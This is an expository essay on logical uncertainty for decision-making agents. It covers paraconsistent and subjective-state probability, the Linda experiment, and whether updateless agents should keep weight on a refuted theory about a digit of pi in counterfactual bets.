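Seidenfeld and colleagues also show that an incoherent agent can learn from a computation by using Bayes' rule as if it were coherent. In their example, the agent samples points in the circle without a Stooge. It knows that the hit rate is 2/π but treats the rate as uncertain. As the number of draws grows, its probabilities almost surely concentrate on the true value, and the rate of incoherence based on the stake approaches zero.

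This partly answers Savage. If the agent charges 50 cents for "even" and the gambler may trade only one $1 share, the agent can lose at most 50 cents. Spending more than that to calculate the digit would be wasteful.

### Do the rival accounts lack a decision theory?

Seidenfeld and colleagues also complain that none of the accounts with altered spaces explains how an agent should use its probabilities to make decisions. This is easy to do for a simple bet. An agent using Garber's rules can give each parity a probability of one half, multiply each payoff by its probability, and add the results to get an expected value of $4,950.

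The counterfactual bet takes more work because the agent has to know what the predictor does if the digit is even. Under Garber's rules, the statements about the digit, the agent's policy and the payment are separate units, so the designer has to connect them, for example by adding the premise "if the digit is even and the agent's policy is to pay, the agent receives $10,000" and making the agent certain of it. With premises like this for each case, paying is worth $4,950 again. The altered spaces therefore permit a decision theory, even though Hacking, Garber and Gaifman didn't supply one.

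Rates of incoherence don't provide a complete one either. They concern a bookie who trades at posted prices, whereas the predictor rewards a policy. They also treat any weight on "even" as an error. In the counterfactual bet, a weight just above 1% is enough to make the agent pay. Measured by the stake, this error is small, with a rate of about 0.01. But a weight of zero has a lower rate, and the agent then refuses to pay.

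The complaint also leaves out work in economics. Barton Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999) describes agents who make choices while considering states in which a statement and its negation are both true. Philosophers call such states impossible possible worlds.

### Reading the states off the bets

Lipman infers an agent's states from how its preferences change with the information it receives. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2023), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, object that nobody could observe an agent's preferences after every possible piece of information. They also argue that describing the agent's options in terms of the real states, as Lipman does, already gives the agent a hint about which states are possible.

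They use bets on sentences instead. Each bet lists some sentences and pays a fixed sum if at least one of them is true. An agent perceives that φ implies ψ if adding φ to a list that contains ψ never changes what the bet is worth to the agent. If φ can be true only when ψ is, adding φ creates no new case in which the bet pays.

Let C be the conjunction of the PA axioms that prove the digit is odd. One ticket pays $100 if the digit is odd, and another pays $100 if the digit is odd or C is true. Someone who had the proof would value both tickets equally. An agent that is certain of C but gives "odd" a probability of one half values the first ticket at $50 and the second at $100. This difference shows that the agent treats as possible a state in which C is true and "odd" is not. If it also believes that every number is even or odd, the digit is even in that state, as in T-even.

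In a later version of the paper, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026) prove that such states exist whenever the agent's ranking of bets meets two very weak conditions. Every bet must rank at least as high as itself, and if bet A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A must rank at least as high as C. There is then a set of states, each with a list of the statements true in it, that reproduces exactly the implications the agent perceives. More than one set may do this. If the agent distinguishes only finitely many cases, there is a smallest set that explains its bets and a largest set compatible with them.

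A state can be inconsistent, with both a statement and its negation true, or incomplete, with neither true. Explosion applies only where the agent notices it, so a statement that the agent perceives to imply everything is true in no state. If the agent saw at once that everything follows from PA plus 0 = 1, that theory would be true in no state. T-even would still be true in some state as long as the agent missed its contradiction, so the agent would bet differently on the two theories even though they are equivalent in classical logic.

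An inconsistent state makes some choices ambiguous. Suppose an agent with $100 can keep it or exchange it for a ticket that pays $10,100 if "even" is true and nothing if "odd" is true. The agent considers two equally likely states. In one, only "odd" is true. In the other, both are true, so the ticket's description gives two different payoffs. The ticket's expected value is $5,050 if it pays $10,100 in the inconsistent state, and zero if it pays nothing there.

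Piermont and Zuazo-Garin give two rules for such cases. Under the *sparse* rule, the agent prefers an option only if its worst reading beats the other option's best reading. Neither option qualifies here, so the rule doesn't rank them. Under the *MaxMin* rule, the agent compares the worst readings and so keeps its $100. If only "even" were true in the second state, the ticket would be worth $5,050 without any ambiguity, and the agent would prefer it under both rules. Either way, the agent considers only the payoffs in the description, so the naive bettor's $1 billion doesn't affect its choice.

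The 2026 version also separates two ways of learning. An agent that learns an outside fact discards the states that conflict with it, as when someone looks at the detectors and sees which way the photon went. An agent that realises one statement implies another adds statements to the states it already has. If it calculates the digit and realises that C implies "odd", then "odd" becomes true in its T-even state too. The model removes that state if the agent also sees that "even" and "odd" together imply everything, because every statement then becomes true in it. Otherwise, the state survives with both parities true. An agent that reasons well therefore loses T-even once it has refuted it, and an observer who studied its bets after the calculation would find no weight on T-even.

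### Where the 85% comes from

The main example in the 2026 version is a well-known experiment about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. According to Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 85% of subjects ranked three statements in this order, from most to least likely: "Linda is active in the feminist movement", "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", and "Linda is a bank teller". Ranking the second statement above the third is a mistake, because a conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts.

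In the original report, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), 85% of 88 undergraduates gave this full order when ranking eight statements by how much Linda *resembled* a typical member of each class, not by how probable each statement was. That order breaks no rule of probability, because a feminist bank teller can resemble Linda more than a bank teller does.

Other subjects ranked the same eight statements by probability. Among students with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the conjunction above "bank teller", as did 90% of graduate students with some training and 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science. Tversky and Kahneman then gave 142 undergraduates only those two statements and asked which was more probable, and 85% chose the conjunction. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) attribute the 85% figure to this two-statement version, the clearest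 source for it as a finding about probability.

The error is real, then, but it is less clear that the subjects believed in a state where Linda is a feminist bank teller and not a bank teller. They may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", which would make their answers consistent. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman had 119 new subjects rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason for that reading, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. The figure fell to 57% when the simpler statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement.

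Piermont and Zuazo-Garin suggest using bets to distinguish subjects who read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist" from those who read "and" as "or". The subject starts with a bet on the conjunction, "bank teller and feminist", and is then offered a bet that also pays on "bank teller". The added statement gives the first group a new way to win. The second group gains nothing, because for them "bank teller" already implies the conjunction.

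Betting also seems to reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 subjects which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% chose the conjunction. They suggest that a bet makes people think about cases where one choice would pay and the other wouldn't. For a theory that infers states from betting behaviour, the 56% is the more relevant figure, although these subjects chose between two single statements rather than between lists.

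People can also keep missing an implication after a lot of practice. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin describe an experiment by Esponda and Vespa (2014) in which a subject and two computers vote on whether a hidden colour is red or blue, and the subject earns $20 if the majority is right. If the colour is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3. The subject's vote matters only when the computers disagree, which can happen only if the colour is blue, so the subject should always vote blue. After 40 rounds, 80% of subjects still weren't voting strategically. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) surveys other experiments in which people lose money through similar failures.

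### Weights for a designer

Anyone building an agent for the counterfactual bet needs a number for T-even, which the altered spaces do not supply. Hacking, Garber and Gaifman allow the agent to give "even" a probability of one half, but they also allow 0.001, at which it would refuse to pay.

Choosing weights to keep the worst error small, as measured by rates of incoherence, is not sound in general. As a fraction of the stake, the error in a price p for "even" is p if the digit is odd and 1 − p if it is even, so the worst error is smallest when p is one half. But the same argument would price each of the ten possible values of the digit at 50 cents, for a total of $5, and a gambler who didn't know the digit could then profit at a rate of 80%.

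Subjective state spaces are mainly useful to an observer, who can use them to infer the weights an agent already has. A designer could act as the observer of their own bets before doing the calculation. If they would pay $50 for the upgrade on the $100 ticket, they give T-even a weight of one half, and they can write that weight into the successor. Slepnev wanted a logical prior to contain its creators' ignorance, and this is a way to measure that ignorance.

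Eliciting all the weights this way would take a lot of bets, because twenty statements can form more than a million different lists, and establishing a single implication requires checking that it holds whatever else is on the list. Nobody could ever settle a bet on the 10^100th digit, so the designer would have to ask about digits that someone will eventually calculate.

The designer would also have to decide which of their own missed implications the successor should inherit. The bets of someone who makes the mistake in the Linda problem and of someone who hasn't calculated a digit of pi both reveal a state in which one statement is true and something it implies is not. The designer would want to correct the first error before writing the program and keep the second, but could not tell them apart from the bets.

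## Probability in logics that tolerate contradiction

Once someone has calculated the digit and found it to be odd, the result contradicts T-even's axiom that it is even, and any sentence follows in another line or two. Weighing proofs by length no longer helps, because it relies on the contradiction taking a long proof to reach. A state in which the digit is both even and odd can explain an agent's bets, but what else holds in that state depends on which implications the agent happens to notice. *Paraconsistent* logics provide fixed rules for reasoning from a contradiction without deriving every sentence.

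### Blocking explosion

Jain and Basu (2026), in *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency*, use a simple paraconsistent logic called mbCiw. A valuation in this logic gives every sentence the value 1 or 0. "And", "or" and "if" work as they do in classical logic. At least one of φ and not-φ must have the value 1, but unlike in classical logic, both may.

A conclusion follows from some premises if it has the value 1 in every valuation that gives all the premises 1. This makes the second step of the classical argument for explosion, from "φ or ψ" and not-φ to ψ, invalid. If a valuation gives φ and not-φ the value 1 and ψ the value 0, then "φ or ψ" has the value 1 because φ does, so both premises have the value 1 but the conclusion doesn't. Modus ponens, the step from φ and "if φ then ψ" to ψ, remains valid.

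The logic also has a symbol ∘ for consistency. The sentence ∘φ has the value 1 unless φ and not-φ both do. No valuation gives all three of φ, not-φ and ∘φ the value 1, so together they imply every sentence. A reasoner can therefore restore classical logic for chosen sentences by marking them as consistent. Logics with such a symbol are called logics of formal inconsistency.

In these logics, the value 1 need not mean that a sentence is true. Basu and Jain (2026), in *Paracomplete Probabilities*, read 1 as the presence of evidence and 0 as its absence. On that reading, a valuation that gives 1 to both "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" describes someone who has evidence for each, though the digit may be only odd.

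### When a sentence and its negation can both hold

To get probabilities, spread a total weight of 1 over the valuations, and let p(s) be the weight of those that give s the value 1. Then

p(s) + p(not-s) = p(s or not-s) + p(s and not-s).

For any sentence A, P(A) + P(¬A) = P(A ∨ ¬A) + P(A ∧ ¬A), because each side counts a valuation once if only one of A and ¬A holds in it, and twice if both do. In classical logic, the terms on the right are 1 and 0, so P(A) and P(¬A) add up to 1. In mbCiw, the first term is still 1, but the second can be larger than 0.

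Let s be "the digit is odd", and suppose that p(s) is 0.7 and p(not-s) is 0.5. The rule gives 0.7 + 0.5 = 1 + 0.2. Both s and not-s hold in valuations with a total weight of 0.2, only s holds in another 0.5, and only not-s holds in the remaining 0.3.

These numbers make poor betting prices. Two tickets that each pay $1 would cost $1.20 together, but only one can pay, so a gambler could sell both to the agent and gain 20 cents whatever the digit was. The prices would be fair only if both tickets paid together one time in five.

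The overlap also changes how an agent adds up cases. For any sentence b,

p(b) = p(b and s) + p(b and not-s) − p(b and s and not-s).

Without the last term, the valuations in which both s and not-s hold would count twice. Bayes' theorem needs the same correction whenever someone calculates p(b) by splitting it into cases.

### From Mares to the six measures

Edwin Mares combined such probabilities with Bayesian reasoning in *Paraconsistent probability theory and paraconsistent Bayesianism* (1997). Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello write in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) that he was the first to consider probabilities over a variant of first-degree entailment. That logic was designed for a computer that collects information from several sources, not all of them reliable. The computer can mark a sentence as true, false, both or neither.

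In *Paraconsistent probabilities* (2016), Bueno-Soler and Carnielli instead used logics of formal inconsistency. These keep the law of excluded middle, which makes "s or not-s" always true, so a sentence and its negation can both be true but not both false. Brian Weatherson had argued in 2003 for probabilities based on a *paracomplete* logic, one that gives up this law, because someone with little evidence either way might reasonably have low confidence in both a sentence and its negation.

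In 2021, Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad returned to first-degree entailment and divided an agent's attitude to a sentence into belief, disbelief, conflict and uncertainty, with weights that add up to 1. Unlike an earlier four-part scheme by Michael Dunn, theirs did not need to assume that all events were independent, an assumption that had made Dunn's scheme unsuitable for conditional probabilities.

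Borja Macías and colleagues add a six-way split by separating reliable from unreliable attitudes. They illustrate it with belief in God among a country's residents. The weights in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Residents it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable belief | Believers who claim certainty | 0.3 |
| Belief | Believers who are not fully convinced | 0.1 |
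| Conflict | People with reasons on both sides | 0.3 |
| Disbelief | Atheists who admit they could be wrong | 0.1 |
| Reliable disbelief | Atheists who claim certainty | 0.1 |
| Uncertainty | People with no reasons either way | 0.1 |

The probability of a sentence is the sum of conflict, belief and reliable belief, which is 0.7 here. The probability of its negation is the sum of conflict and the two kinds of disbelief, which is 0.5. These totals are the same as before, but a tenth of the weight now supports neither side. So 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.9 + 0.3, where 0.9 is the weight that supports at least one side and 0.3 is the conflict. The amount of conflict can't be worked out from the two totals alone.

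Borja Macías and colleagues acknowledge that "reliable" is a slightly misleading word. It means that the agent is unwilling to change its mind, so a reliable agent can still be mistaken. For example, convinced believers and convinced atheists both count as reliable, though at least one group is wrong.

Their model case for reliability is a mathematical conjecture. A mathematician may not know whether it is true, but knows that it is either true or false, not both, and that a proof or refutation would settle it for good. The digit's parity fits this description exactly. But if an agent gives ∘s a probability of 1, all its weight goes to reliable belief and reliable disbelief. Conflict and uncertainty are then zero, p(s) + p(not-s) = 1, and the six measures reduce to ordinary probability.

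The updating rule doesn't preserve T-even's weight either. When an agent learns something new about s, it chooses new totals for the six measures and rescales the weight within each. If it calculates the digit and acquires full reliable belief in "odd", the other five measures drop to zero, so it would refuse to pay in the counterfactual bet.

### Keeping the consistent parts

Another approach keeps classical logic but never uses all the premises at once. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox motivates this approach. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and a person accepts any claim with a probability of at least 0.99. For each ticket, they accept that it will lose, but they also accept that some ticket will win. Together, these 1,001 claims are inconsistent. Kyburg responded by giving up the rule that someone who accepts two claims must also accept their conjunction.

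A person can still combine claims within a *maximal consistent subset*, a consistent group of premises that would become contradictory if any other premise were added. The lottery has 1,001 such groups, each leaving out one claim. "Ticket 1 will lose" follows from 1,000 of them, and the group that leaves it out implies that ticket 1 will win. A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from every group.

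If PA is fixed and the premises in dispute are "even" and "odd", an agent that hasn't calculated the digit can still see that they exclude each other. It therefore finds two groups, T-even and T-odd. Weighting the groups equally gives the equal weights that UDT1.5 assumed. But the groups are supposed to be consistent, and T-even isn't, so the agent gets this answer only by using a consistency test that misses long contradictions. Once the agent calculates the digit, only T-odd is left.

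If the agent may also drop axioms of arithmetic, T-even no longer has to disappear entirely, but the result depends on how the axioms are written. Suppose refuting "even" takes all seven axioms of Q. If those axioms are listed separately, seven of the eight maximal groups contain "even". Joining them into one sentence leaves two maximal groups, only one of which contains "even", so the share drops from seven eighths to one half even though the premises have the same content.

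### Weakening the premises

In *An Approach to Inconsistency-Tolerant Reasoning About Probability Based on Łukasiewicz Logic*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2026) keep events two-valued and look for conflicts among claims about their probabilities. They allow the statement "s is probable" to be partly true, to a degree equal to the probability of s. The claim that s has a probability of at least r is then true to degree 1 − r + P(s), or 1 if that sum is greater than 1.

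One of their two proposals redefines a valid argument as one whose conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise. If s is true to degree 0.5, then so is not-s, but an unrelated sentence may have degree 0, so it doesn't follow from s and not-s. Modus ponens can also fail. If s has degree 0.5 and t has degree 0, then "if s then t" has degree 0.5, so both premises are half true and the conclusion is false. Modus ponens is guaranteed to work only when the conditional is a theorem.

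Their other proposal weakens the premises according to how inconsistent they are. For example, suppose one adviser claims that "odd" has a probability of at least 0.7, and another that "even" has a probability of at least 0.5. No ordinary probability satisfies both claims. The best compromise gives "odd" 0.6 and "even" 0.4, which makes each claim true to degree 0.9. The degree of inconsistency is therefore 0.1, and lowering each bound by 0.1 removes the conflict.

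This compromise is a sensible way to settle a disagreement between advisers, but it works badly for T-even. Let C again be the conjunction of the axioms that prove the digit is odd. It is inconsistent to claim that C is certain and that "even" has a probability of at least one half, because P(C) + P(even) can't exceed 1. The compromise lowers each bound by 0.25, leaving C at 0.75 and "even" at 0.25. The agent would then doubt the rules of addition and multiplication because of an unfinished calculation. An agent that hadn't noticed that C rules out "even" would see no conflict to repair, and one that had noticed should doubt "even" rather than C.

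### Weights of certainty

Jain and Basu give each premise a weight between 0 and 1, which is a lower bound on how certain the premise is. Their approach belongs to the tradition of possibilistic logic, in which a conclusion is only as certain as the least certain premise used to reach it. The weight of "A and B" is the smaller of the weights of A and B, and weights don't add up as probabilities do.

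They use the example of a self-driving car. Its camera detects a pedestrian with certainty 0.85, its radar detects no pedestrian with certainty 0.75, and its laser scanner, in their set-up, detects a red traffic light with certainty 0.9. Two measures describe the conflict:

- *Contradictoriness* is the degree to which the premises support some sentence together with its negation. Here it is 0.75, the smaller of the two weights about the pedestrian.
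- *Triviality* is the degree to which they support every sentence whatsoever. Here it is 0, because a valuation in mbCiw can make all three reports hold.

In classical possibilistic logic, these reports would make every sentence certain to degree 0.75, including that the road is clear. In the new system, the conflict about the pedestrian affects nothing else, and the claim that the light is red keeps its degree of 0.9.

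In T-even, if the axioms of PA have weight 1 and "the digit is not odd" has weight 0.5, then "odd" is certain to degree 1, because the calculation uses only axioms with weight 1. The contradictoriness is 0.5, and the triviality can stay at 0. These weights give no support to the naive bettor's $1 billion.

But anyone who understands the question knows that a digit can't be both odd and not odd. If the agent adds this knowledge by marking "odd" as consistent with a weight of 1, triviality rises to 0.5. Every sentence is then half certain, and the $1 billion reappears. The system therefore protects the agent only if the agent leaves out this knowledge about digits.

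### Does the contradiction stay in one digit?

Numbers are connected by equations, unlike pedestrians and traffic lights, which are separate matters. None of the 2026 systems described here contains arithmetic. If someone adds the axioms of PA to a logic like mbCiw, the effect of T-even's extra axiom depends on its wording.

Suppose the axiom is a denial, "the digit is not odd". Classical arithmetic would combine this with "every digit is odd or even" and conclude that the digit is even, but mbCiw blocks that step. The denial can contradict the theorem that the digit is odd and have almost no other effect. This keeps the contradiction local, but the agent learns nothing about a world with an even digit. If, under the rules of the counterfactual bet, the predictor pays $10,000 when the digit is even, the agent can't conclude that the predictor pays.

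Suppose instead that the axiom is an equation, "the digit is twice some number". Say that the calculation gives 7 and the axiom makes the digit 4, which is twice 2. Then the trouble spreads without any use of explosion:

1. Both values belong to the same digit, so 7 = 4.
2. PA has an axiom that numbers with equal successors are equal. Applying it four times gives 3 = 0.
3. Multiplying by any number n gives 3n = 0.
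4. Therefore n = n + 3n = 4n, which is twice 2n. Every number is even.

Any other even value leads to the same result, because 7 differs from every even number by an odd number. If the value is 8, the second step gives 0 = 1, so all numbers are equal. If it is 4, all the digits of pi are even, and the prize in the counterfactual bet equals the payment, since $10,000 and $100 differ by a multiple of 3.

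Even so, not every equation has to hold. Robert Meyer and Chris Mortensen studied inconsistent arithmetics in which the numbers run in a cycle, like the hours on a clock. With three numbers in the cycle, 3 = 0 and its negation both hold, as do 4 = 1, 5 = 2 and so on with their negations, but 0 = 1 doesn't hold.

Graham Priest's inconsistent models better preserve arithmetic on small numbers. In one kind, numbers behave normally below some enormous N, but N and all larger numbers merge into one, so "N = N + 1" is both true and false. Every truth of ordinary arithmetic remains true, though some also become false. Equations between numbers below N are unaffected, so $100 and $10,000 stay distinct.

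Priest's logic blocks step 2 of the earlier argument, which would carry the contradiction down from N to 0. In that logic, "if A then B" means "not-A or B", which can hold just because A is both true and false. B therefore doesn't always follow from A and "if A then B", so a reasoner who wants to confine the contradiction to large numbers has to give up modus ponens.

Such a model also cannot easily single out the 10^100th digit. Arithmetic can express "this digit is 8" as the claim that a certain equation has a solution in whole numbers. If the solution is allowed to be larger than N, both sides of the equation can merge into N, so the claim can come out true for every value of the digit. For an early digit, we can avoid this by requiring a solution below N. But if the equation for the 10^100th digit has no solution that small, the equation for the next digit probably has none either. A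 contradiction placed beyond N therefore tends to affect all the distant digits together, while someone who accepts T-even means to change only the 10^100th.

### An unfinished calculation is not a contradiction

An agent that hasn't calculated the digit believes that it is either odd or even, but not both, and doesn't know which. Paraconsistent probability describes this poorly, because it still requires a sentence to be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it. A calculation is essentially a chain of equations and uses of modus ponens, which a logic like mbCiw allows, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must still be certain that the digit is odd.

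Reading "even" as "not odd", the sum rule becomes

1 + p(even) = 1 + p(odd and even).

The agent may now give "even" a probability of one half, which classical coherence forbids. But because it is certain that the digit is odd, it must also give "odd and even" a probability of one half. Someone who simply doesn't know whether the digit is odd or even would not be half confident that it is both.

A gap seems closer to ignorance than a conflict does. In the logic that Basu and Jain use, both a sentence and its negation can have the value 0, and a further symbol marks the sentence as lacking evidence. An agent that has done none of the calculation has no direct evidence for either parity. But if it puts all its weight on this gap, both parities get a probability of zero, and it has no reason to accept any bet on the digit, however good the odds. The probability of one half came from the agent's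 knowledge that one parity must hold and that nothing favours either, and a gap leaves out that knowledge.

Conflict better describes a case where two programs have calculated the digit and disagree. One has a bug, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent can record evidence for both answers and keep using the programs' other results, as the car keeps using its report of the red light. It should still expect one of the answers to be wrong.

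### Acting on both answers

Borja Macías and colleagues list probability functions and ways of updating them as their results, but no rule for choosing actions. Jain and Basu come closer to such a rule by suggesting that a car could switch to emergency caution when contradictoriness reaches 0.5 and report a sensor failure when triviality rises above 0. These thresholds are useful for safety, but an agent can't use them to decide whether a possible $10,000 is worth a certain $100.

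We can try to build a rule by multiplying each payoff by the probability of the parity that produces it. If both parities hold, the agent receives both payoffs. With probabilities of 1 for "odd" and 0.5 for "even", paying in the counterfactual bet is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 1 × 100 = $4,900.

The agent pays, although it is certain that the digit is odd. This looks like what Slepnev wanted from a smart agent. But the agent also calculates the same $4,900 value for the ordinary bet on "even" with the same stakes, so it accepts that bet too and loses $100, because nobody will ever pay it for the digit being even.

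## Whether a refuted theory should keep its weight

An agent that has calculated the digit no longer needs T-even to predict anything. T-even can still affect what the agent does, and in the proposals so far, the designer decides whether it does. UDT1.5 holds its weights fixed, so T-even always keeps its weight. An agent that uses a logical inductor's prices stops giving T-even weight after the calculation, unless the designer has it keep using the prices from an early day.

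### The case on each side

The case for keeping T-even's weight is Slepnev's argument about the successor. An agent that will drop T-even has a reason to rewrite itself or sign a binding promise while it is still ignorant, which an agent that keeps the weight doesn't need to do. Keeping the weight also helps in situations the agent didn't foresee. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* points out that an agent can't think through every possible commitment when it comes into existence. If it acts on its original weights, it can honour commitments that it would have made but never thought of.

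The argument for dropping T-even is that nobody ever collects the $10,000, so an agent that pays loses $100 in every consistent account of the world.

In the discussion of Slepnev's 2012 post, one participant explained why the usual argument for UDT may not apply to mathematics. UDT normally compares policies across a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an agent learns from an observation only which of those worlds it might be in. A calculation can show that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes the value of every policy. The participant did not know how an agent should balance its old valuation against its new one, but leaned toward refusing to pay.

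Slepnev thought a fixed logical prior was very likely to be right for someone deciding what kind of AI to write, but he found the problem much harder for someone deciding which decision theory to follow themselves.

### The moment that fixes the weights

Suppose one designer writes an agent on Monday, when nobody knows the digit, and another writes one on Tuesday, after a colleague has announced that the digit is odd. Monday's agent pays and Tuesday's refuses. Both are consistent over time, and neither wants to rewrite itself. The argument about rewriting therefore supports only keeping the weights an agent started with, and a designer can't use it to decide whether the agent should pay.

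Cole Wyeth, who wrote *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* in 2025, spent a week asking updateless decision theorists how far back an agent should go, and found no agreement. The strongest view is that it should go back as far as possible, even to before its creation, because other agents may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point it would know nothing about the universe, except perhaps what it could work out by pure reason.

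But pure reason is enough to determine the digit. A reasoner with no evidence but unlimited time to think would know that the digit is odd and refuse to pay, while one with neither evidence nor time wouldn't even know that 0 and 1 are different. Going further back removes knowledge of the world, but it doesn't settle how much mathematical knowledge to remove with it.

Wyeth finds it more sensible to start when the agent comes into existence, or shortly afterward, once it knows some basic facts about the universe. The bet on the digit still depends on small details, since an extra hour of computing before that moment could change it.

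The moment at which an agent fixes its weights also affects which deals it can make. In Dai's problem, the paperclip maximizer and the staple maximizer can agree that whichever controls the universe will hand it to the other. Suppose the paperclip maximizer fixed its weights before anyone knew the digit, but the staple maximizer fixes its weights only after calculating it. The digit is odd, so the staple maximizer willingly promises that it would have handed over control if the digit had been even. But it would have broken that promise, because it would have calculated that the digit was even, put all its weight on "even" and kept the universe. The paperclip maximizer can predict this, so it refuses the deal, although its own weights would favour the deal if the staple maximizer would keep its word.

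Disagreement about the digit is a much smaller obstacle to the deal. If both agents fixed their weights before the calculation, they can hold very different opinions about the digit and still both gain. The paperclip maximizer gains as long as it gives "even" a weight above about one in ten billion, and the staple maximizer gains as long as it gives "odd" at least that much.

One commenter on Slepnev's post suggested looking for problems in which two updateless agents fail to coordinate only because they fixed their weights at different times. Such examples might point to a principle for choosing when to fix them. This example favours fixing them early, because the agent that fixes them late loses a deal worth 10^20 staples to it. But the benefit of fixing them early comes from what other agents can then expect of the agent, and its early beliefs may be poor.

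### Changing the prior without updating on evidence

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that competition will push AI systems to commit before they have thought of everything that matters. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and the first to throw away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. An agent in such a contest has a reason to commit as soon as it can.

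An agent chooses its policy from the viewpoint of a particular moment, which Macé and colleagues call *time 0*. A *closed-minded* agent sticks to its plan whatever new possibilities it later thinks of. When an *open-minded* agent thinks of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had at time 0 if it had known of that possibility then. It then switches to the best policy under that prior among those consistent with its past actions. In ordinary Bayesian updating, by contrast, evidence moves weight between possibilities the agent has already considered.

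Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that moves first. Alice scores 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives on, −1 if she swerves after the predictor drives on, and −10 if they crash. Her policy is to drive on regardless, because a predictor that foresees this will swerve. But the predictor drives on, and it occurs to her for the first time that it might be crazy and drive on whatever she does. Suppose she decides she should have assigned probability p to the predictor being crazy. Always driving on then has an expected score of −10p. Swerving when the predictor drives on has an expected score of −1, because both kinds of predictor will drive on against that policy. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if p is above 1/10.

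A sane predictor can exploit this by driving on just to give her the idea. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no agent can both rule out this kind of exploitation and always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They would rather the agent follow that policy, even though others will sometimes exploit the agent.

In the bet on the digit, the agent considers both parities from the start. Calculating the digit settles which parity is correct without adding a new possibility, so this rule gives no reason to remove T-even's weight. Macé and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because they leave open whether and how an agent should update on logical evidence.

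The agent might still change its decision if it thought of a new possibility, such as that the predictor had searched for an odd digit. One proposal, called *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged when a new possibility appears. The odds of "even" to "odd" then stay the same, so the new possibility affects the decision only if paying and refusing have different results under it. Critics object that thinking of a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones.

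Open-mindedness also weakens one advantage of being updateless. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded if it expected to acquire beliefs it does not now endorse, or if a fixed policy would be easier for other agents to predict.

### The same digit every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a predictor that returns every week and always uses the same digit. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks for $100 each week, forever. If it is even, the predictor pays $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid. A UDT agent makes the same calculation every week and always pays. Demski suspects that many people who would pay at first would feel foolish by the hundredth week, having paid $10,000 for the sake of a case that was never real.

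His second example, Lizard World, makes the difficulty more general. Suppose an agent's prior gives some weight to a world of lizards who reward it if its policy is to decide as an updating agent would. If Earth and Lizard World each have a weight of one half, and the reward is above $4,950, UDT refuses the counterfactual bet on Earth. Years of evidence that it lives on Earth make no difference, because it judges policies by its original weights. Even if Lizard World had a weight of one in a million, a reward of $5 billion would be enough to make it refuse.

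T-even and Lizard World influence the agent in the same way. The agent has ruled out both, and in both it is rewarded for what it does in the real world. A designer who wants the agent to keep T-even's weight but ignore Lizard World needs a reason to trust one part of the prior more than the other, because the structure of the two problems doesn't justify treating them differently.

UDT's defenders usually assume that the prior matches the problem they are discussing. Demski objects that a real agent has to learn which problem it faces, and needs a broad prior to do so. A broad prior will contain possibilities like Lizard World, so an agent that never updates may never act on what it learns.

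Let P₀ be the agent's initial weights, and Pₙ its weights after updating on everything it has observed by time n. UDT always uses P₀, while an agent that always updates uses Pₜ at time t. A condition that Demski calls *Eventual Learning* is a compromise between the two. The agent follows UDT but uses P_f(t) at time t, where f(t) may lag behind t but must increase without limit, so every observation is eventually included in the update.

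Suppose f(t) is half of t, and the agent calculates the digit in week 10. It pays through week 19 and stops in week 20, when its weights first include the calculation. If the predictor instead uses a new digit each week, and the agent can calculate each digit only in the week of the bet, the agent keeps paying because its weights never include the latest result. This is close to what Demski wants, which is for an agent that faces a new coin each week to learn to pay.

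The condition sets no length for the lag, and even an agent with no lag satisfies it. An agent can also do worse by learning too early. If it calculated the digit long before the predictor's first visit, it would refuse on that visit, and by its own initial weights it would have done better not to calculate the digit. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn, and does not insist on it as a rule of rationality.

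He also considers leaving UDT unchanged and restricting the prior so that P₀ eventually recommends the same actions as P₁, P₂ and so on. This would limit how much one possibility can depend on what the agent does in another. It is an open problem whether such a prior can be broad enough for learning and still lead the agent to pay in counterfactual bets. In the weekly bet on one digit, any agent that met the condition would eventually have to stop paying.

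### Which changes to the prior count

Demski's main argument concerns how an agent decides which prior to use. Suppose researchers know exactly what humans value and only have to choose a prior for an updateless AI. They would like to give it their own prior, but they can't describe it completely. They have narrowed it down to P₁ and P₂, and the AI will be able to work out which is right. If P₁ is right, an AI that keeps averaging the two could cause a catastrophe, so the researchers would want it to update on which prior is right.

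According to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, any agent that is still working out which prior it endorses is in a similar position. Open-minded UDT therefore lets the agent correct its prior when it thinks of a new possibility or finds better principles for setting weights. It does not let the agent change its prior just because a coin landed tails, since that does not show that one half was the wrong weight before the toss.

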